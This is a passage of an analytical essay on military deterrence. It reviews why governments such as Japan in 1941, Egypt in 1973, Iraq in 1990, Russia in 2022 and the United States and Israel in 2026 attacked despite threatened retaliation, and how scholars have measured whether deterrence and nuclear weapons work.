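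The junta also expected to lose little by attacking. Britain had announced that it would withdraw HMS Endurance, its patrol ship in the area, and had denied many islanders full British citizenship. Argentine leaders thought Britain would protest and then negotiate, and that the United States would stay neutral. Galtieri later said he had considered a British military response very unlikely. Britain's nuclear weapons did not deter him, since hardly anyone would have believed a threat to use them over the islands.

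The junta hoped for political gains and misjudged its enemy, so it did not knowingly choose a disaster. The theory of gambling for resurrection fits its behaviour better after the task force sailed. The junta could still have withdrawn as part of a deal, but retreating in front of the crowds it had encouraged would probably have cost it power. It fought instead, and lost both the war and power. Galtieri was out of office within days of the surrender, and in 1986 a military court sentenced him to twelve years in prison for his conduct of the war.

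### Honour, revenge and sacred values

Few Argentines stood to gain materially from the islands, yet many who hated the junta supported the invasion. They cared about a national claim that Argentine schools had taught for generations. Honour and revenge can also be reasons to fight, and they have little to do with money or security. Someone who wants revenge may count the enemy's suffering as a gain in itself.

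A sacred value is one that people refuse to trade for material benefits. In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007), Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues asked Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students how they would react to hypothetical peace deals. Each deal required the person's own side to give up something important, such as land in the West Bank or the right of refugees to return. Some versions added money or another material benefit. In others, the enemy would also give up something it held sacred.

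The material benefit made the deal more acceptable to people who did not regard the issue as sacred, but people who did became angrier and more supportive of violence when the deal included it. They reacted less harshly when the enemy made a painful symbolic concession of its own that brought them no material gain.

*War as a Moral Imperative* (Ginges and Atran, 2011) later reported that the likelihood of success affected people's support for military action less than their support for diplomacy. These experiments used hypothetical choices, and most participants had no power to start a war. The 2007 study also tested offers rather than threats. A threat might cause the same anger, since it too treats something sacred as tradeable, but it might also frighten people into restraint.

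### What would have to be threatened?

How such aims affect deterrence depends on what satisfies them. The comfortable attacker from the first section had a prize of 10 and faced threatened damage of 100. Suppose honour adds 50 to what it can gain. In the middle column, the chance of success is still 80%.

| What brings the extra 50 | Attacks if the chance of retaliation is below | The same with a 40% chance of success |
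|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no extra gain) | 8% | 4% |
| Winning the prize | 48% | 24% |
| Fighting, whatever the result | 58% | 54% |

Better defences still deter an attacker that wants to recover sacred land, because it gains nothing if the attack fails. But they barely deter an attacker that sees fighting as honourable in itself, even in defeat, just as they barely deter a desperate one.

The table assigns a number to honour, but a leader who strictly holds a value sacred would reject any such number, and no amount of material damage would deter him. But he may hold more than one thing sacred, and hesitate if an attack would endanger a holy city or the survival of his people. He may also wait if attacking now would ruin the chance of a successful attack later. A defender can sometimes also weaken the motive, at little loss to itself, with an apology or a symbolic concession.

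A threat to a biased leader himself deters him more than an equal threat to his country. The leader in the opening example expects to gain 0.22 from his war. A personal penalty worth 0.6 to him, imposed only if he loses the war, lowers his expected gain by 0.24, which is enough to stop him. An expected loss of 0.24 to the country would lower it by only 0.024. But a threat to remove him works only if he believes he can keep his position by staying at peace. Once the war has begun, the same penalty gives him a reason to keep fighting, so an enemy that wants him to stop may have to offer him a safe way to end the war.

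## What did governments that started wars expect to happen?

Argentina's junta thought Britain would protest and then negotiate, so it never had to decide whether the Falklands were worth a war. Other governments have attacked after clear warnings of what would follow. For five such decisions, we can ask what retaliation the leaders foresaw, what they hoped would limit it, what they expected if they did not attack, and which explanation best fits the evidence.

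The evidence is uneven. Japan's leaders kept minutes and Saddam Hussein taped his meetings, but outsiders know little of what Vladimir Putin said in private, and accounts of the American decision to attack Iran in 2026 come largely from unnamed officials.

### Japan, 1941

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937. In July 1941 it moved troops into southern Indochina, and the United States froze Japanese assets and cut off oil in response. Japan bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States and had roughly two years' supply in reserve.

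Japanese leaders knew how much stronger the United States was. In August, Colonel Hideo Iwakuro, just back from Washington, told them that the United States made about twenty times as much steel as Japan and five times as many aircraft, and put the overall ratio at ten to one. Friar Musings' *Momentum to War* (2026), an essay on a personal blog, recounts that the government's Total War Research Institute concluded in the same month that Japan would lose any war with the United States. The War Ministry and army intelligence made similar estimates.

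On 6 September the leaders met before the emperor at an imperial conference. They decided to be ready for war by the end of October while they continued to negotiate, and to attack quickly if the United States refused their requests, according to *The 6th Imperial Conference*, a commentary from JACAR, the digital archive of Japan's historical records. On 12 October the foreign minister, Teijiro Toyoda, still saw "room for an agreement", according to a record at JACAR. But the war minister, Hideki Tojo, refused to withdraw the army from China, and within a week he became prime minister.

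Tojo's government expected the war to end without Japan conquering the United States. Its plan for ending the war, adopted at liaison conferences between ministers and military chiefs, was to seize the oil and bases of Southeast Asia and help Germany and Italy force Britain to surrender, after which the Americans might lose the will to continue. This plan relied heavily on Germany. According to the summary in *Appendix No 2* of a postwar military history, the liaison conference had concluded in late October that the European war would probably be long, and noted that German forces had reached the outskirts of Moscow. The Soviet counterattack there began two days before Japan bombed Pearl Harbor.

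The navy was confident about only the first two years. On 1 November the finance minister, Okinori Kaya, asked when Japan could go to war and win. Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, replied, "Now! The time for war will not come later!" The exchange appears in *Japan's Decision for War* (1967), an English edition of the conference records.

Nagano's answer makes sense given what Japan's leaders expected to happen if they waited. Naval planners expected Japan's fleet to fall from about 70% of the strength of the American fleet in 1941 to about 30% in 1944. The navy also warned that by late 1942 or early 1943 it would be unable to support Japanese forces anywhere in the Pacific, according to Friar Musings' *From Dialogue to War*. Tojo told the imperial conference of 5 November that if Japan waited, it would become "a third-class nation after two or three years". Three weeks later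 the American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, called on Japan to withdraw from China and Indochina. JACAR records that another imperial conference formally decided on war on 1 December.

The records therefore support preventive war as an explanation for Japan's decision to fight better than ignorance of American strength. They also suggest why the two sides did not settle. Any oil the United States sold would have helped Japan fight its next war, and Japan had occupied southern Indochina while its diplomats were negotiating in Washington. The United States could also have cut off the oil again at any time.

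Japan's leaders still made serious mistakes. Planners expected to lose 800,000 to 1 million tons of merchant shipping a year, but Japan lost nearly 4 million in 1944. The leaders also assumed that the United States would fight if Japan seized only the British and Dutch colonies. That was uncertain, and attacking Pearl Harbor made an American compromise far less likely. As late as March 1941, the navy had only an "extremely rough study" of how to fight the United States and Britain, according to *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy*, another postwar military history. The leaders estimated the enemy's strength well but hardly examined why an enemy that strong would agree to stop fighting.

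### Egypt, 1973

Anwar Sadat, Egypt's president, also attacked a stronger opponent, but he had a much better idea of how his war might end. Israel had held the Sinai since 1967. In 1971 Sadat offered to reopen the Suez Canal if Israeli forces withdrew part of the way, but the talks failed. The Cairo Review's *Miscalculations and Legacies* recounts that in 1973 his adviser Hafez Ismail warned Henry Kissinger, then President Nixon's national security adviser, that war would come if diplomacy did not progress.

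Israel and the United States doubted that Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, would go to war. Israeli intelligence assumed that Egypt would not start a war it was certain to lose. According to Quandt (2023), Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, refused to consider a political alternative because she was sure that Israel could easily win if deterrence failed. Martin Indyk, cited in the Cairo Review, judged that Kissinger thought Sadat a "buffoon" who could not resort to force and would be worse off if he did.

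Israeli analysts were largely right about the military balance in 1973, but Sadat planned only to cross the canal, hold a strip of land on the far side, and make the great powers take the dispute seriously. He was not trying to retake the whole Sinai by force. Suppose Egypt had a 5% chance of reconquering the Sinai and a 60% chance of holding such a strip until a ceasefire. Sadat could find the attack worthwhile because of the 60% chance, even if an Israeli analyst who considered only the 5% chance would find it absurd.

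Egyptian leaders expected Israel to hit back hard, as it had in the war of attrition, and some planners feared thousands of deaths in the canal crossing alone. They hoped to limit the damage by covering the troops with Soviet anti-aircraft missiles for the first 10 kilometres or so beyond the canal, and by threatening Israeli cities with Soviet Scud missiles if Israel bombed Egyptian ones. Sadat also expected the United States and the Soviet Union to stop the fighting before it went too far.

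Israel's presumed nuclear weapons did not prevent the attack. A threat to use them over a strip of occupied desert, far from Israel's main cities, would have been hard to believe. After almost a year of research in American archives and interviews with participants, the research organisation CNA concluded that Israel probably took some steps to ready its nuclear weapons during the war, but this does not show what Sadat believed beforehand. He may have kept his aims small partly because he feared those weapons, but he also had reason to stop near the canal because his air-defence missiles could protect his troops there.

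Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October 1973. Fewer than 300 Egyptians died crossing the Suez Canal. On 14 October, under pressure to help Syria, Egypt sent its tanks beyond the range of its anti-aircraft missiles and lost about 250 of them. Israeli forces then crossed the canal and surrounded an Egyptian army before American and Soviet pressure ended the war. More than 2,500 Israelis and several times as many Egyptians died in the war.

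Sadat nevertheless got much of what he wanted. Ofer Israeli, in an article on the war's consequences, argues that it led directly to the Camp David accords of 1978. Israel had returned the Sinai by 1982. Sadat had been looking for a settlement since 1971, so the war probably changed Israeli and American minds more than his own. It showed that Egypt would fight and could fight well, which his warnings had failed to do. Private information about resolve, together with a stalemate that Sadat found intolerable, is therefore a good explanation for this war. Kipnis (2023) recounts that Kissinger later blamed the surprise on poor political analysis by the countries that were attacked.

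### Iraq, 1990

When Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, Iraq owed tens of billions of dollars from its eight-year war with Iran. Kuwait had lent some of that money and would not cancel what it was owed. It was also pumping more oil than it had agreed to, which lowered the oil price Iraq depended on.

A well-known explanation is that the American ambassador, April Glaspie, unintentionally gave Saddam permission by telling him at a meeting on 25 July that the United States took no position on disputes between Arab states, such as Iraq's border dispute with Kuwait. The Daily Beast's *Docs Show Saddam's Conspiratorial Thoughts* (2011), a short summary of a New York Times report on captured Iraqi records, concludes that he badly misread the meeting and came to believe the United States would not intervene.

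Glaspie's own report of the meeting indicates that she did not give Saddam permission to invade Kuwait. Informed Comment (2011), a blog by the historian Juan Cole, quotes her cable, in which she brought up the Iraqi troops massing at the border and asked Saddam, "What are your intentions?" Cole argues that her remark about Arab disputes concerned only the exact line of the border.

The captured records also show that Saddam did not think of the United States as friendly. Hal Brands and David Palkki, who studied them, were struck by "how consistently and virulently hostile" his view of it was, as quoted in the student thesis *Saddam Hussein and the US Origins of the First Gulf War*. But he seems to have doubted America's willingness to fight much more than its hostility. In the Iraqi transcript of the July meeting, he told Glaspie that American society could not accept 10,000 dead in one battle.

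*The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered* (2023) adds that Saddam feared what the United States and Israel would do with their power as the Soviet Union withdrew from world affairs in late 1989 and early 1990. He expected American dominance to last about five years, until Japan and Germany restored a balance.

This fear doesn't fit the simple model of preventive war. A state that expects its position to improve in five years should normally wait. Attacking early makes sense only if it doubts that it will survive those five years, and Saddam's debts and suspicions may have made him doubt it. But he also had a financial motive, because his government was bankrupt and Kuwait's oil would have been attractive whatever he believed about the end of the Cold War.

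A misreading of Glaspie also cannot explain why Saddam stayed in Kuwait. From August 1990 to January 1991, he watched the United States and its allies assemble a vast army in Saudi Arabia, and the United Nations set a deadline for him to leave. By then he may have thought that retreat would endanger his rule more than defeat would, or that enough American casualties would bring a settlement.

Woods, Palkki and Stout (2012), in *The Mother of All Battles*, quote Saddam as calling the war "beneficial for us" in 1993, two years after it had destroyed much of his army. They judge that invading Kuwait eventually destroyed his regime, because it began a conflict with the United States that ended only in 2003. His remark may have been bravado, but it is consistent with his counting his own survival as success. The evidence as a whole suggests that fear, debt and a low opinion of American resolve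 led him to invade, though historians still disagree about how much each mattered.

### Russia, 2022

Before invading Ukraine, Putin could foresee sanctions and weapons deliveries, but he had little reason to expect a war with NATO. In November 2021 President Biden sent CIA director William Burns to Moscow to warn Putin, and in December Biden told him on a video call that the United States and its allies would respond to an invasion with strong economic measures. Biden also said publicly that he would not send American troops to fight in Ukraine.

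Putin seems to have expected to win before even those measures hurt. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, reported in 2022 that Russia had planned to complete the invasion in ten days and annex Ukraine by August. Russia attacked a country of about 40 million people with fewer than 200,000 troops, which makes little sense unless its leaders expected most Ukrainians not to resist.

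In March 2022, CIA Director William Burns told Congress he believed Putin had assumed that Ukraine was weak and easy to intimidate, that European leaders were distracted, and that the Russian army could win quickly with few losses. Burns said Putin also thought Russia's large foreign reserves had protected its economy from sanctions. Russia held about $630 billion in reserves, and Western governments froze nearly half of it within days. Burns served a rival government and spoke after the first Russian setbacks, so his account is not neutral, but it fits well with how Russia invaded.

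Putin also had some reason to be optimistic, because Russia had met almost no armed resistance when it seized Crimea in 2014, and the first sanctions had been mild.

These expectations explain why Putin thought Russia would lose little by invading, but not why he wanted to invade. John Mearsheimer and others argue that he feared a shift in power. NATO had promised in 2008 that Ukraine would one day join, and after 2014 its members trained and armed Ukrainian forces. If Putin thought Ukraine was moving permanently out of Russia's reach, he would have expected an invasion to become harder each year he waited. In his speech on 24 February 2022, he called NATO's expansion a matter of life and death for Russia.

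Others put more weight on Putin's ideology than on NATO expansion. Ukraine had no date for joining NATO, and several members opposed admitting it soon. In July 2021 Putin published an essay claiming that Russians and Ukrainians were one people. Four months into the war he compared himself with Peter the Great, who he said had only taken back what was Russia's.

A disputed report might help separate the two explanations. In September 2022 Reuters reported, citing people close to the Russian leadership, that Putin's envoy Dmitry Kozak had reached a provisional deal to keep Ukraine out of NATO and Putin had rejected it. The Kremlin denied this. If the report is true, Putin wanted more than Ukrainian neutrality. But he may also have believed that a later Ukrainian government would break the promise, which would be a commitment problem.

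Finland's case is similarly ambiguous. It joined NATO in 2023, more than doubling the alliance's land border with Russia, yet Russia did not attack it. This suggests that Putin cared about Ukraine in particular, but Russia may have held back only because its army was already fighting in Ukraine.

Misjudgement has the best evidence of the three explanations, but it has to be combined with one of the others. A leader who expects an easy war still needs a reason to start it, and Putin did not stop when the war proved much harder than he expected. In September 2022, after his original plan had failed, he called up 300,000 reservists.

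### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and military commanders on 13 June 2025. Iran fired missiles at Israeli cities until a ceasefire twelve days later. On 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites, and Iran responded by firing at Al Udeid, an American base in Qatar. *President Trump Just Set a New Goal for the Iran War* (Carlin, 2026) calls that response limited.

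On 28 February 2026, during negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme, the United States and Israel attacked again on a much larger scale. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and President Trump said he wanted to change the regime. Iran fired at Israel, American bases and the Gulf states, and almost all shipping stopped in the Strait of Hormuz, the route for about 20% of the world's oil supply.

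Officials had foreseen much of this. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Trump before the war that Iran might close the strait, according to Mint's *Trump knew the risk of Iran blocking the Strait of Hormuz*. The Jerusalem Post's *Gabbard warned Donald Trump an Iran attack could close Hormuz*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, warned Trump of attacks across the region, heavy casualties, and the possibility that killing Khamenei would bring more radical leaders to power.

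Trump disputes that anyone foresaw the attacks on the Gulf states. "Nobody expected that. We were shocked," he said on 16 March. A US official and two people familiar with the intelligence contradicted him in NDTV's *Trump Claims Surprise Over Iran Retaliation Against Gulf Allies Despite Warning*. One of them said such retaliation was not "a guarantee" but was on the list of possible outcomes.

Trump may have heard the warnings and thought them unlikely to come true. He told his staff that Iran would probably give in before it closed the strait, and that the American military could deal with any attempt, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Humiliating War Miscalculation Exposed*, which also summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. But in November he said he had initially thought oil would reach $300 a barrel, according to JNS's *Trump wants ‘real deal’ with Tehran that is ‘acceptable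 to me’* (2026). If he did, he can hardly have been shocked that Iran attacked the region that exports it. However, leaders' statements after a war has gone badly are weak evidence of what they thought before it.

Iran's threats had not deterred the attack, partly because its earlier responses had done much less harm than its threats suggested. When the United States killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in 2020, Iran fired at a base in Iraq and killed no Americans. Its missile attacks on Israel in April and October 2024 did little damage, and in June 2025 it did little harm to American forces. By 2026 it had also lost many of its air defences, and its ally Hezbollah in Lebanon was much weaker. Its threat to close the Strait of Hormuz was harder to believe because closing it would also hurt Iran's own oil exports.

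But these earlier cases were a poor guide, because Iran's leaders had held back to protect their regime, and in February 2026 the attackers were openly trying to destroy it. Suppose Iran retaliates with everything it has 5% of the time when its leaders feel safe, and 80% of the time when they expect to be overthrown. The chance of four limited responses in a row while they felt safe would be about 81%, but those responses would provide almost no evidence of how Iran would respond if its leaders expected to be overthrown.

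The same problem has since weakened American threats. A government that expects more strikes whatever it does has little reason not to retaliate. A ceasefire and a peace memorandum collapsed, and in July the United States struck Iran hours after Trump vowed to restore a blockade of its ports, according to Associated Press' *US attacks Iran and Tehran retaliates across the Middle East* (2026). In early September the United States struck again, and Trump threatened far heavier attacks if Iran hit back. Iran fired missiles and drones at four countries anyway, according to The Indian Express' *Why did US attack Iran again?*

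Ynet's *Trump was warned an Iran war could spiral* (2026) reports that by late August, after six months of war and failed diplomacy, Trump was relying on sanctions and a blockade. In early December, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*, Iran's top security official said the strait would stay closed until the United States met seven conditions, while the White House said the strait's shipping lanes were open. CBS also reported a count by the data firm Kpler of at least 19 attacks on ships in and near the strait between 1 and 27 November. Oil still cost over 30% more than before the war.

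Iran's retaliation has been painful for the United States but not ruinous. Carlin puts the American dead at 23 or more, and the Defense Department estimated in November that the war had cost it $48.3 billion. Much of the harm fell on the Gulf states and on fuel buyers around the world, who had no part in Trump's decision. A threat to hurt them could deter him only as far as he cared about them or about how fuel prices would affect American voters. That effect was considerable. Republicans lost the Senate on 3 November, and Vice President JD Vance wrote the next day that "the reason we lost is the war."

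Trump said later that month that he would do it again, because Iran must not have a nuclear weapon. If he sincerely expected a nuclear-armed Iran to be a disaster, he could accept a great deal of retaliation to prevent it, as in other preventive wars. The administration claimed that Iran needed two to four weeks to make a bomb and would then use it, but NDTV reported that American intelligence did not support this. Inspectors had found no evidence that Iran was building a weapon, but Iran had kept them out of the sites bombed in 2025, so nobody outside the country could verify what had happened to its enriched uranium.

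Less is public about what Israel's government expected. It had more to fear from an Iranian bomb, and after the missile attacks of 2024 and 2025 it had a better idea of what Iran could do to its cities. By December Benjamin Netanyahu, now a caretaker prime minister, was openly calling for a return to war. According to CBS News, his opponents pointed out that major fighting could let him form an emergency government and delay his departure. That would give him a personal motive for a new attack, but it is not evidence of why he attacked in February.

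### Comparing the five decisions

| Attacker | Doubts about an opponent's resolve or strength | Fear that waiting would be worse | Misjudgement of the war | Leaders' own interests or ideals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1941 | Some, about American resolve | Strong evidence | Strong, about how the war would end | Some: the army would not leave China |
| Egypt, 1973 | Strong: Israel doubted Egypt | Some: a stalemate with no end in sight | Little before the attack | Little evidence |
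| Iraq, 1990 | Strong, about American resolve | Some, but disputed | Strong | Some: Saddam counted his survival as success |
| Russia, 2022 | Some, about Ukraine's will to fight | Disputed | Strong | Disputed: Putin's view of Ukraine as Russian |
| United States and Israel, 2026 | Some, about Iran's willingness to close the strait | Disputed: the nuclear programme | Strong for Trump, unclear for Israel | Little evidence for February |

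The five wars in the table were chosen because they happened, so they cannot show how often deterrence fails. Even if threats had stopped ninety-five other governments that were just as frightened or overconfident, the table could look the same.

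## How often does the threat of retaliation work?

Successful threats are hard to count because they usually leave no evidence. A government that considers an attack and drops the idea may issue no order, move no troops and keep no record that anyone proposed it. Peace doesn't prove that a threat worked, either. For example, the United States has not invaded Canada for two centuries, but mostly for reasons other than fear of Canadian retaliation.

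Most researchers have therefore studied crises, where they can see both the threat and what followed. The political scientist Patrick Morgan distinguished two stages of deterrence. In general deterrence, the prospect of retaliation keeps a rival from challenging the defender. In immediate deterrence, the rival has already threatened an attack and the defender tries to stop it from going further. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2025) point out that general deterrence has already failed once a crisis erupts. Studies of crises thus leave out the threats that worked best, because those threats prevented a crisis.

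### Two counts of the same crises

The best-known count comes from political scientists Paul Huth and Bruce Russett, who in *What Makes Deterrence Work?* (1984) examined 54 cases of extended deterrence, in which a state tries to protect another country. Their later list has 58 cases, the earliest from 1885. In each case, a challenger threatened a smaller state and a defender responded with a military threat. Huth and Russett counted deterrence as a failure if the challenger then used force that killed more than about 200 people, or won substantial concessions by threatening force, as Hitler did at Munich in 1938. By this standard, deterrence succeeded in 34 of the 58 cases, or 59%.

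The 1984 study found that threats succeeded more often when the defender had close economic and political ties to the country it was protecting, and when the local military balance favoured the defender. A formal alliance did not make success more likely. Huth (1988), in *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War*, added that the defender did better if it could deny the attacker a quick and decisive victory. He also found that defenders did best during a crisis when they matched the challenger's military moves without going beyond them, and when their diplomacy was firm but left room for compromise.

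Lebow and Stein (1990), in *Deterrence*, reviewed most of the same cases and reached a very different result, accepting only ten as real attempts at extended deterrence and at most two of those as successes. They discarded most of the others because they saw too little evidence that the defender meant to fight or that the challenger seriously meant to attack, and a threat can't have stopped an attack that nobody intended.

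Huth and Russett, for example, counted the 1946 dispute over Turkey as a success for American deterrence, relying on British intelligence reports of Soviet troop movements that March. Lebow and Stein disagreed, citing historians who thought the Soviet pressure on Turkey was purely diplomatic. They also disagreed about 1970, when Syria sent forces into Jordan and Israel threatened to intervene. Huth and Russett counted this as a success for deterrence because deaths in the fighting stayed below their threshold. Lebow and Stein called it compellence because Syria had already attacked and the threat made it stop.

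Huth and Russett replied in *Testing Deterrence Theory* (1990) that documents showing what leaders intended are often unavailable, so they had looked at what governments said and did. They also argued that Lebow and Stein confused attempting deterrence with meeting the conditions for its success. If we count only cases in which the defender showed its resolve, we cannot use them to test whether showing resolve helps.

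Both sides had a good point. Visible preparations don't reliably show a government's intentions, because a government that is bluffing makes them too. But a researcher who judges intentions case by case already knows how each crisis ended, and may be tempted to conclude that a challenger who backed down was never serious.

Some outcomes are also neither clear successes nor clear failures. American threats did not prevent the Soviet blockade of West Berlin in 1948, but the Soviet army did not seize the city. Huth and Russett counted this as a success, while an earlier study by Alexander George and Richard Smoke counted it as a failure. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* uses a new set of cases from 1895 to 1985 and treats compromise as a midpoint between success and failure. Another reanalysis, *Practicing Coercion*, reports that Lebow and Stein's data support the main hypotheses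 of deterrence theory better than the data compiled by the theory's supporters. The low success rate that Lebow and Stein found therefore does not by itself refute the theory.

### Why strong threats can look weak

If strong threats stop most challengers before a crisis begins, we should expect threats to have a low success rate in crises. This is a selection effect, a bias that arises because the cases we observe are not a random sample of all cases.

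Suppose 1,000 governments are tempted to attack a country whose ally has clearly promised to defend it, and another 1,000 are tempted to attack a country whose ally has made only a doubtful promise. In each group, 900 are opportunists who want an easy gain and 100 are determined.

Only 9 opportunists and 50 determined governments start a crisis when the promise is clear. When the ally then repeats its threat, all 9 opportunists back down, but only 10 of the determined governments do. When the promise is doubtful, 450 opportunists and 90 determined governments start a crisis. If the ally does make a threat after all, 360 of the opportunists and 9 of the determined governments back down.

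| | Clear promise | Doubtful promise |
|---|---|---|
| Tempted to attack | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Start a crisis | 59 | 540 |
| Back down during the crisis | 19 | 369 |
| Attack | 40 | 171 |
| Success rate among crises | 32% | 68% |
| Success rate among all those tempted | 96% | 83% |

Doubtful promises allow more than four times as many attacks as clear ones, but they would appear to work twice as well in a study that looked only at crises. Clear promises would look worse in that study because most of the challengers who start a crisis despite a clear promise are determined. When each kind of challenger is considered separately, clear promises work better even during a crisis.

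Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal warned in 1989 that case studies of deterrence were misleading because they concentrated on crises and wars, where deterrence had already failed. *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon 2002) used this idea to explain the disagreement over the 58 cases. Lebow and Stein kept only the cases in which the threats were credible, which meant the challengers had expected resistance and gone ahead anyway, so it is unsurprising that few of them then backed down.

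Fearon compares two crises that Germany entered. In 1902 and 1903, it used gunboats to collect debts from Venezuela after inquiries in Washington suggested that the United States would not object. When President Theodore Roosevelt concentrated a large fleet in the Caribbean, Germany accepted arbitration, although it was doubtful that Roosevelt would have gone to war. In July 1914, the German chancellor apparently thought from the start that Russia was about as likely to fight as not. Russia's mobilization did not make Germany back down, even though it was a far more believable threat than Roosevelt's.

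*Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (Fearon 1994) found that when a major power defended a country against a minor power, its threat worked in 18 of 20 cases (90%). In the other 38 cases, threats worked 16 times (42%). The minor powers almost certainly knew beforehand that Britain or the United States was stronger. Fearon thinks most of them were testing whether the major power cared enough about a distant issue to fight, and stopped when it showed that it did.

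If Fearon is right, anything that shows in advance that a defender will fight should prevent crises but make threats fail more often in the crises that still occur. Alliances and geographical closeness fit this pattern. Both were associated with a greater willingness to fight and with less success in the crisis, although the correlations with success were weak, at −0.12 and −0.17. Trade fits less well, since it predicted fighting but had almost no relation to success. Fearon was also reinterpreting known results, which supports his theory less than predicting new ones would.

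Selection does not rule out the psychological explanation either. The determined challengers who remain in a crisis are often the desperate leaders Lebow and Stein describe, and they may also be the most likely to misread a threat. But a low success rate in crises cannot show that they misread threats, because well-informed challengers who had already accepted the risk would behave the same way.

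Signorino and Tarar's *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence* (2006) reanalysed the same data with a statistical model in which the attacker anticipates what the defender will do. Contrary to Huth, it found that alliances, nuclear weapons, arms transfers, trade and the long-term military balance all affected whether deterrence succeeded. It also found that as a factor favouring the defender increases, the chance of war can rise before it falls. For example, if the defender has a 10% chance of fighting and the attacker therefore has a 90% chance of attacking, the chance of war is 9%. It rises to 30% if those chances are 50% and 60%, then falls to 9.5% if they are 95% and 10%. A promise to defend an ally may therefore lead to more wars if the attacker only half believes it than if the promise is firm or was never made.

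Signorino and Tarar's model correctly predicts more than 96% of the attackers' choices, but a model with many variables can fit 58 cases closely without predicting new ones well. They also acknowledge that selection effects may still distort the results, because the model begins after the challenger has made its threat.

### The hope of a quick victory

In his 1983 book on conventional deterrence, John Mearsheimer concluded that the success of non-nuclear threats depends largely on the attacker's war plan. Threats usually fail when the attacker believes it can win quickly and with few losses through a blitzkrieg, a fast armoured attack that makes the enemy's army collapse. They usually work when the attacker expects a war of attrition, in which each side slowly wears the other down. An attack with limited aims, which seizes some land before the defender is ready, is harder to deter than a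 war of attrition but easier than a blitzkrieg.

One of his main cases is the German attack on France. Hitler wanted to attack in the autumn of 1939, but his generals expected a stalemate like that of the First World War, and he kept postponing it. Early in 1940 the army adopted a new plan to send most of its tanks through the Ardennes forest and cut off the Allied armies in Belgium. Germany attacked in May. Its enemy and what it stood to gain had not changed, so the new plan plausibly explains why it stopped postponing. But bad weather also caused many of the postponements, and Hitler had been ready to attack with the earlier, worse plan.

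The reviewer Andrew Rasiulis criticised Mearsheimer for neglecting how military plans relate to political goals. Japan attacked in 1941 without expecting a quick victory over the United States, because its leaders thought waiting would be worse. A state with a limited aim may also be willing to attack from a poor military position, as Egypt was in 1973. A more basic problem is that leaders may decide to attack first and then, through motivated bias, come to believe they will win quickly.

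Huth tested a version of Mearsheimer's argument on his 58 cases. He compared the two sides' forces at the scene, the forces each could mobilize within a few months, and their total military and industrial strength. If attackers hope for a quick victory, the first two comparisons should matter most. They did, and the balance of total strength had no effect he could distinguish from chance.

### Denial, punishment and alliances

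Huth's result suggests that denial works better than punishment. Forces at the scene can stop an attack, while industrial strength mainly lets a defender inflict losses on the attacker over a long war. The inequality in the first section gives one reason to expect this. An attacker can discount punishment if it doubts the defender's will to retaliate, but a strong army in its path reduces its chance of success whether or not anyone retaliates later.

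However, the two methods are hard to separate in the data. A strong local force both blocks an attack and increases the attacker's losses, and a defender that moves troops to the scene also shows that it cares about the dispute. Fearon's reading casts further doubt on one of Huth's two balances, the ratio of forces that could mobilize quickly. That ratio favours the defender mostly when a major power defends against a minor one, so its apparent effect may come from which disputes minor powers choose to start. Signorino and Tarar also did find that long-term strength had an effect. The evidence for denial is therefore only suggestive, and it concerns invasions of other countries, where stopping an army is possible.

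Alliances promise both denial and punishment, and the evidence that they deter is strongest in studies that include years without a crisis. In 2003 Brett Ashley Leeds studied pairs of states from 1816 to 1944 and found that a state was less likely to start a dispute with a target whose allies had promised to defend it. This is consistent with the poor record of alliances during crises, because it concerns whether disputes start at all. But in 2015 Michael Kenwick, John Vasquez and Matthew Powers compared states before and after they formed defensive alliances, and found little evidence that the alliances had prevented disputes. States often seek allies when they expect trouble, which makes alliances look less useful than they are. They may also avoid promising to defend countries that are likely to be attacked, which would make alliances look more useful than they are.

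Where a country stations forces to protect an ally may matter as well as what it promises. *Being There*, which uses yearly data on American deployments since the Second World War, argues that forces stationed near an ally but not on its soil may make the situation less stable. An offshore fleet adds military power, but it can sail away, so it may be weaker evidence that its government would fight.

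### Do nuclear weapons prevent wars?

The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz wrote in 1988 that the probability of major war between nuclear-armed states "approaches zero" (discussed in Zatsepina 2026, *Waltzing into uncertainty*). In 2009 Robert Rauchhaus tested this claim using yearly data on pairs of states. He found that when both states had nuclear weapons, war was far less likely but minor clashes were more likely. When only one state had them, disputes and wars were both more likely.

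Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller questioned these results in 2015. They pointed out that Rauchhaus's estimates implied that a pair of nuclear states was about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. Such a figure can arise when the data contain no wars between nuclear states, because nothing then limits the size of the estimated effect. Using methods they considered more suitable, Bell and Miller found no significant difference in wars or minor clashes for these pairs. They agreed that pairs with one nuclear state had more minor clashes but found no increase in wars. They suggested that countries take on wider interests after acquiring nuclear weapons and so quarrel with more states.

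Suppose the record contains 400 years of relations between pairs of nuclear-armed states (two pairs over ten years count as twenty), and that similar pairs without nuclear weapons fight a war once every 200 years. If nuclear weapons made no difference, we would expect two wars in the record, but there would still be a 13% chance of seeing none. If the record showed none, counting a single borderline conflict as a war would shrink the estimated effect from complete prevention to a halving of the risk.

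There have been too few opportunities for war to measure the effect of nuclear weapons with Bell and Miller's method, so their result does not show that the weapons fail to prevent wars. The reasons to expect a large effect come mainly from theory and from what leaders said in crises, and they apply best to full-scale war between states that could destroy each other.

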